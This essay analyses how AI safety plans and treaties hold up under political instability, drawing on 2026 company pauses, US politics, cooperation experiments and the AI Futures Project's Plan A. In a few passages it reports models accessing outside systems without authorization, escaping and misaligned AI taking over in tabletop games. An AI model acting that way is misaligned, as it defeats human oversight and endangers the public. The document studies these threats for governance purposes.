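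Others think companies should plan for more kinds of failure. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI explained in August 2026 that most of its framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff using a model built for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that its tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it learned. Planning for more scenarios might have caught some of these problems earlier. However, someone has to update and practice every extra plan, and a company with forty unpracticed plans may be less ready than one with three that it practices.

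Companies can commit firmly to a few responses and test them against many scenarios. OpenAI's stop system, for example, is useful whether a model is hacking another company, escaping or behaving strangely for reasons nobody understands yet. It helps with many kinds of incidents inside the company, but it can't recover stolen weights.

The commitments could also depend on different triggers. OpenAI's thresholds are based on a model's capabilities, but both of its pauses followed a model's actions. A rule to stop the work involved after any unauthorized access to an outside system would have applied in both July and September, without requiring agreement on how capable the models were. The rule would cause some false alarms, but these would be tolerable if the pauses were short.

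On November 30, Anthropic chose to pause the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its policy lets it pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, which also leaves it free to resume. A firmer rule would name the evidence needed to restart and someone outside the product teams who must approve the restart. Companies would do best to write that rule before a pause, because once one begins, every week of delay costs them money.

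## Planning for AI when governments and agreements may not last

Political instability is the chance that the governments, laws, agencies or agreements a plan relies on will change or fail. AI companies' published rules mostly leave out political events, such as a war or the closing of a regulator. People who propose AI laws and treaties often do too, because they assume that the governments involved will stay committed. In the earlier payoff table, adding one scenario with a political breakdown was enough to change a government's choice from a licensing law to response capacity, whether it decided by averages, worst cases or regret.

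### Five kinds of breakdown

Suppose a country licenses the most capable AI models, an agency tests each model before release, and a treaty commits a rival country to do the same. Five kinds of events could each damage a different part of this plan.

| Event | What the plan loses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A new government has other priorities | Leaders who want to carry it out | The law and the agency, for a while |
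| The legislature repeals the law | Companies' duty to apply for a license | The testers' skills and companies' voluntary rules |
| The agency loses its staff or independence | Reliable test results | The law on paper |
| War breaks out | Inspections abroad, shared information and ministers' attention | Domestic law, perhaps with new emergency powers |
| The treaty collapses | Assurance that the rival is also holding back | Everything at home, but with less support |

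The loss of staff or independence is the hardest to notice. Companies keep applying for licenses and the agency keeps granting them, but nobody there can tell anymore whether a model is dangerous. Other parts of the plan that are triggered by the agency's tests may then never take effect.

The remedies differ too. Paying a university to keep a second team of testers helps if the agency loses its staff, but does little if the legislature repeals the law. A planner who writes one scenario called "political breakdown" therefore can't tell which remedy to prepare. Splitting the scenario is useful here, provided the planner sets its total weight first.

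These events also tend to happen together. A new government might repeal the law and cut the agency in the same year, and the rival might then leave the treaty. If each event has a 10% chance, the chance of all three is much higher than the 0.1% you would get by treating them as independent.

### Washington in the second half of 2026

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call.

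President Trump's tone on AI risk changed several times that fall. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*, September 2026). The same day, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that concerns about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for his next meeting with Chinese leader Xi Jinping.

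On October 4 Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force" (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...*, October 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the US far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, November 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, November 2026).

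A planner who treated each statement as a new scenario would have started over four times in ten weeks. But statements aren't policy, and these had something in common. In November, Trump was willing to talk about managing risks but opposed strict rules and worried about falling behind China. It is safest to assume that his support for any particular measure could change within weeks.

Meanwhile, Amodei, who opposes a general pause, made his proposals more specific. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading AI companies. Under his proposals, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

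David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that companies shape regulation to suit themselves, for instance by supporting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. That is a reasonable worry about any bill that a large company helps to write, but it concerns who should write the rules and who should pay, not whether outside testing would find dangerous models.

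On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators wouldn't have needed a license, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

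Several states already had laws that a federal override could affect. The details below come from *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and, for the audits, from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

| State | Takes effect | Main requirements for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
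| New York | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which partly answers the worry about small rivals.

An AI company deciding in late 2026 whether to prepare for the Illinois audits had to guess whether the requirement would survive until 2028. Research on policy uncertainty suggests that some companies in this position will put off spending, and they may not be ready if the law stays. A cheap first step, such as keeping the records an auditor would want, would be useful whether or not the law survives.

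### When groups cooperate against a shared danger

A treaty depends on several governments, so it can fail when any one of them changes its mind. It can also fail because governments are uncertain about the danger. Mengesha cites experiments on this problem in favor of a registry of crisis plans. In those experiments, reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg play a game in groups of ten, without telling them that it was about climate change.

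Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips to a joint project. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each, and the researchers gave each student €11 to pay for them. Every chip contributed earned €0.05 for each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before choosing, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither the target nor the pledges were binding.

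Some groups knew the exact loss and the exact number of chips needed. Others knew only a range for the loss (€10 to €20), for the number of chips (100 to 200), or for both, and a computerized spinning wheel set the unknown amounts at the end. Ten groups played each version.

| What the players didn't know | Average chips per group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
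| The size of the loss | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| The number of chips needed | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation collapsed when players didn't know where the danger began, but not when they were unsure only about the damage. Players who didn't know how many chips the group needed proposed higher targets than players who knew everything (166 chips on average, compared with 152) but gave about half as much. Of the players who didn't know the number, 82% gave less than they had pledged, while 98% of those who knew it gave at least what they had pledged.

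The payoffs explain why. If the group needs 150 chips and you expect each of the others to give 15, giving nothing saves you €6 but costs you €15. If the group could need anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to you, plus the €0.05 that every chip earns you, but an expensive chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the ten players together, so everyone would be better off if all of them bought expensive chips, but each player does better by leaving that to the others.

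A narrower range makes each chip count for more, so buying should become worthwhile below a certain width. In the model, that width is X / (c − b), where X is the loss, c is the cost of an expensive chip and b is what each chip earns for each player. Here that is 15 / (1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* by running three new versions with another 300 students and comparing them with two of the earlier ones.

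| Chips needed | Width of range | Average chips per group | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 150.9 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 153.5 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | 117.4 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | 112.9 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 77.2 | 18% |

With a range of 10, four of the ten groups were certain to avoid the loss, and the other six had a 30% to 80% chance of avoiding it. With a range of 20, every group gave fewer than 140 chips, so all were certain to suffer the loss. Behavior changed between ranges of 10 and 20, as the model predicted.

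### Does this apply to AI?

Nobody knows how capable an AI model has to be before it becomes dangerous, and experts' guesses vary very widely. If governments behave like the students, adding scenarios about how bad an AI disaster could be would do little harm to cooperation, but adding scenarios about the capability level at which the danger starts could do much more. Pretending to know that level would be a poor remedy, because governments have their own experts and would find out.

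Better research may not be enough either. Narrowing the range of possible thresholds from 100 chips to 20 raised contributions by half, but no group avoided disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that governments agreed in 2009 to limit global warming to 2 °C, but then pledged too little to meet that limit. Negotiating a limit doesn't remove the uncertainty, since everyone understands that the real danger may begin at a different point. Other experiments have found that players cooperate even less when they don't know the odds, which is closer to the situation with AI.

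The formula also gives some reason for hope, because a larger average loss would make cooperation worthwhile over a wider range. Varying the size of the loss mattered little in the experiment because the average was always €15. If the loss were €150, the critical width would be about 158 chips, so in theory even the groups facing a range of 100 could have cooperated. An AI catastrophe could be enormous compared with the cost of slowing down, but the experiments didn't test a loss that large. A government that thinks the catastrophe has a one-in-ten chance of being real would also, in effect, divide the loss by ten.

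The students were also equals, and they played for real money only once. The US and China aren't equals in AI, and either might hope to come out ahead by crossing the line first, which wasn't possible in the game. But governments can inspect each other, respond over several years and make their restraint depend on what the others do. The experiments are therefore good evidence about why pledges fail in general, but weak evidence about whether a particular AI treaty would fail.

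Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing countries' incentives instead of relying on fear. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so it was in each country's interest to join as long as the others did. MARPOL, a treaty on pollution from ships, set technical standards for oil tankers that became more useful as more countries adopted them. Agreements like these should also be more likely to survive a change of government, because a new leader who dislikes the treaty would still lose something by leaving it.

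### A plan that depends on a lasting deal

The most detailed proposal for a US–China agreement is *AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people in every way. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

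The deal would ban the sudden jumps in capability that could come from AI automating AI research. It would also make all frontier research public and let other companies and countries catch up. To make relying on a rival safer, each side would be able to destroy computing power the other had built since the deal. For example, the US might build data centers in Mongolia and China might build them in Canada, where a rival could disable them without starting a world war.

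Unlike most AI proposals, Plan A describes how it might fall apart. In *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who contributed to the project, calls collapse of the deal the biggest risk of going too slowly. He mentions the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades until Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years.

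Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the group also estimated about a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were steady, it would be about 6% a year, and the deal would have a 72% chance of lasting five years in good shape but only a 27% chance of lasting twenty.

Those odds affect the recommendation. The AI Futures Project also considered "Plan S", which would shut down AI development. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that he would lean toward something like Plan S if he became convinced stable deals could last for decades. He prefers Plan A largely because he doubts they can, and he thinks the world should use the years a deal provides to make progress on safety. Considering political collapse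 therefore changed which plan the group recommended, but did not stop it from recommending one.

Kokotajlo describes two ways the deal might end. A war over Taiwan could start for reasons unrelated to AI, and the two countries might then stop showing each other their research. Each would fear that the other was racing, and the race would restart with far more computing power than before. Alternatively, a new American president enthusiastic about AI could accept companies' assurances that they had made superintelligence safe. Other countries might not be worried enough to destroy the data centers, because that would wreck their own economies too.

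His group has played out situations like these in about 100 tabletop games, around ten of which began with the two countries already interested in a deal. These games went much better on average. But in roughly two games, governments limited computing power without requiring open research, so they learned little about safety over several years. Then a new administration removed the limits, companies moved quickly to superintelligence, and misaligned AI took over. The games can't show how likely this is, since the players were guessing too. They do suggest that a pause helps little unless people use it to learn something that remains useful after it ends.

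The destruction clause is meant to limit the damage if the deal collapses, but Friedman argues that such exposed data centers could tempt a country to strike first or lead it to destroy them in a false alarm. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an unnamed critic objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction, and asks whether the idea is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The critic adds that China might refuse to sign because an unstable American president could trigger the destruction for some unrelated reason. In reply, one of the plan's authors invites people to propose a better structure and argues that even the loose version would improve on the present.

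Friedman's main objection concerns how the deal would come about. An alarmed president can't simply commit the US for ten years, because Congress writes the laws and controls spending, courts hear challenges, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the story is "deliberately a bit optimistic" about the government's choices. A reader commenting on the post that launched *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) pointed out another missing scenario, in which the government takes over the AI companies. Politicians competing to look tough on AI might favor a takeover, which would change who could keep or break a deal.

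Friedman reports that the people who proposed the deal individually give it a 3% to 15% chance of happening, while 80,000 Hours puts the chance of something like it at 5% to 20%. After accounting for the odds of collapse, the chance that governments adopt the deal and that it still works ten years later is roughly 2% to 10%. That is too low for a plan to depend on, but the attempt could still be worthwhile if the benefits were large enough.

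Since publishing the story, Kokotajlo has changed his mind and now thinks the US should regulate its own companies before asking China to match it. He thinks this would make the US a more credible negotiator and bring benefits immediately, in case AI advances faster than the talks. It also makes the plan less dependent on the deal, since a domestic law is useful even if the negotiations fail.

### Which measures outlast a government?

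Friedman recommends starting with narrow obligations and limited inspections, backed by domestic legislation that can survive a change of leadership. Legislation is one of several ways to make a measure last, and each can fail in a different way.

| Measure | What could end it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Repeal, a court ruling or a failure to enforce it | Slow to pass and to correct |
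| Laws in several jurisdictions | A higher government's override | Conflicting requirements |
| Independent funding | A legislature taking the money back | Less democratic control |
| Private contracts | Expiry, or the parties agreeing to change them | Don't bind companies that refuse to sign |
| Technical standards | Companies switching to another design | Can preserve a bad design |

A statute is harder to undo than a president's order, because repeal takes a vote in the legislature. That also makes mistakes in a statute hard to fix. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass, and the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* warns that the Act will be difficult to amend and could lock institutions into a course that doesn't fit how AI develops. A government can also stop enforcing a statute without repealing it.

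Having similar laws in several states reduces the risk of losing them all to repeal, but it doesn't protect against Congress overriding them all at once. Suppose three states have such laws, each with an independent 20% chance of repeal within five years. The chance that all three are repealed is below 1%. If Congress also has a 20% chance of overriding all three, the chance that none remains rises to about 21%. A law outside the US, such as the EU's, would survive an override by Congress. The laws also need to overlap, since New York's rules on reporting incidents can't replace the Illinois audits.

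Independent funding protects the people who do the work. The Dutch flood program has a dedicated fund for this purpose, and a government could fund AI testing in a similar way, perhaps with a compulsory fee on large developers. The fee shouldn't depend on what the testers find, because companies could then use it to punish them. Funding alone doesn't give testers a right to examine a model, so this measure works best together with a statute that does.

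A cloud provider's contracts could allow it to suspend a customer's model within an hour of credible evidence that the model has escaped. That term would apply until the contract ended, even if the government changed, unless a court or a new law set it aside. It would be useless against a developer that owned its data centers.

Standards last because people build them into equipment. Kokotajlo suggests that governments could require new data centers to include monitoring devices, so that after a few years most data centers would have them. His group estimates that this would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center. A future government that wanted an agreement with China could then start inspections much sooner, even if the present one had no interest in a deal.

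These measures mostly preserve information and preparation. None of them can replace a government that is willing to stop a dangerous training run when it matters. It would still be sensible to combine measures that are vulnerable to different events, such as a state law and a contract, because Congress could override the law without ending the contract. Nobody has compared how long such measures last for AI, so this advice is based on reasoning and examples from other fields.

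### Durable powers in the wrong hands

Measures that survive a change of government will still be in place if the new government is a bad one. Luisa Rodriguez raised this problem when she interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours. If governments decide which algorithms are safe and how companies may use computing power, she said, a president who wanted to become a dictator could abuse that authority. She suggested that someone who expects AI to be easy to control might consider this risk worse than the danger the measures are meant to prevent.

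Kokotajlo disagreed strongly. He thinks a dictator would benefit most from being the only one with superintelligence, and the plan is meant to prevent anyone from getting that far ahead. Open research would also make it harder for a company or president to hide a political agenda in a widely used AI model. This is a good argument for slower progress and publication but a weaker one for the monitoring.

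Under Plan A, governments could physically monitor most of what people do with AI, according to *Is it Actually a Deal?*. If businesses and politicians do most of their work with AI, that monitoring would expose nearly everything. The plan promises that companies won't store some customers' conversations, but the critic thinks a government could easily drop that promise and keep the rest of the plan. One of the plan's authors accepted that the US and China could start with Plan A and switch to a more authoritarian version, but argued that the other plans have the same weakness. In one of the group's own games, the US president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi, even though AI did what people wanted.

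The objection is stronger for some powers than for others, so it helps to ask what the leader you trust least could do with each one. A rule that makes companies publish their safety frameworks gives that leader very little, but with a power to block training, the leader could punish a company that had fallen out of favor. This is plausible, since Kokotajlo himself mentions "battles between Anthropic and the Trump administration" and says the government has been more willing to act against AI companies than he expected.

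Anthropic's leaked bill illustrates the resulting trade-off. Safety advocates disliked its requirement that the government show a court an imminent catastrophic risk, because this would make dangerous models harder to stop, but it would also make the power to stop them harder to abuse. One compromise would be to let the government stop a training run immediately for a few weeks but require a court's approval to extend the ban. This would let the government act in an emergency while limiting the damage a hostile government could do before a judge intervened.

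An expiry date is another safeguard, but it makes a law less durable. It suits surveillance and emergency powers, which are dangerous if they last too long. Duties to publish information do little harm if they outlast their usefulness, so there is less reason to make legislators renew them.

### Does political breakdown belong in a scenario set?

Some people would rather leave political breakdown out of AI planning. One worry is that considering it makes planners despair, since every proposal depends on some institution that might fail. According to conflict theory, this could happen if the prospect of breakdown leaves them no hope of a better option. A 2% to 10% chance that a treaty is adopted and lasts could easily cause such despair.

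The same theory suggests presenting political breakdown together with possible responses, as RAND did with climate risks at the Inland Empire water agency. Alexander writes that he had "kind of been in despair" for a year or two before Plan A, which he now considers the best hope, although he lists several ways the deal could collapse. He helped write Plan A, so his case is only an illustration. No experiment has tested whether scenarios about political breakdown make people give up.

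Another worry is that such scenarios start partisan arguments. If a civil servant writes one in which a particular party wins and ruins the plan, that party's supporters will dismiss the exercise. The civil servant can avoid this by describing what happens to the plan without naming who does it. For example, the agency could lose half its testers under any party. Instability also doesn't require an election, since the statements about hoaxes, guardrails and regulation in 2026 all came from the same president.

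This doesn't remove politics entirely, because people will still disagree about how likely each breakdown is. But they can often agree to test a plan without settling that question. For instance, people from different parties can discuss whether enough of a licensing law's enforcement would survive to reach the 58% threshold from the earlier example, without predicting who will win the next election.

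Leaving political breakdown out of a set of scenarios also favors plans, such as the licensing law, that depend on one government staying committed. Several published sets have this gap. The Government Office for Science treats cooperation between countries as an uncertainty but leaves out what the British government might do. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* is built mainly on how fast AI improves and whether one actor dominates its development.

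Planners can draw some political scenarios from published work. Brookings' *Three potential pathways for US-China relations under Trump* describes three possible courses and judges a longer period of relative calm the most likely. An AI planner could test a proposed treaty against all three, even if they agree with that judgment. For domestic politics, a team could ask supporters of each party to describe the political breakdown they fear most. One side might describe a government that stops enforcing safety laws, and the other a government that uses them to control what AI models tell people. A rule requiring companies to publish their safety frameworks and submit to outside audits would still help somewhat in the first case and would give the government little extra power in the second.
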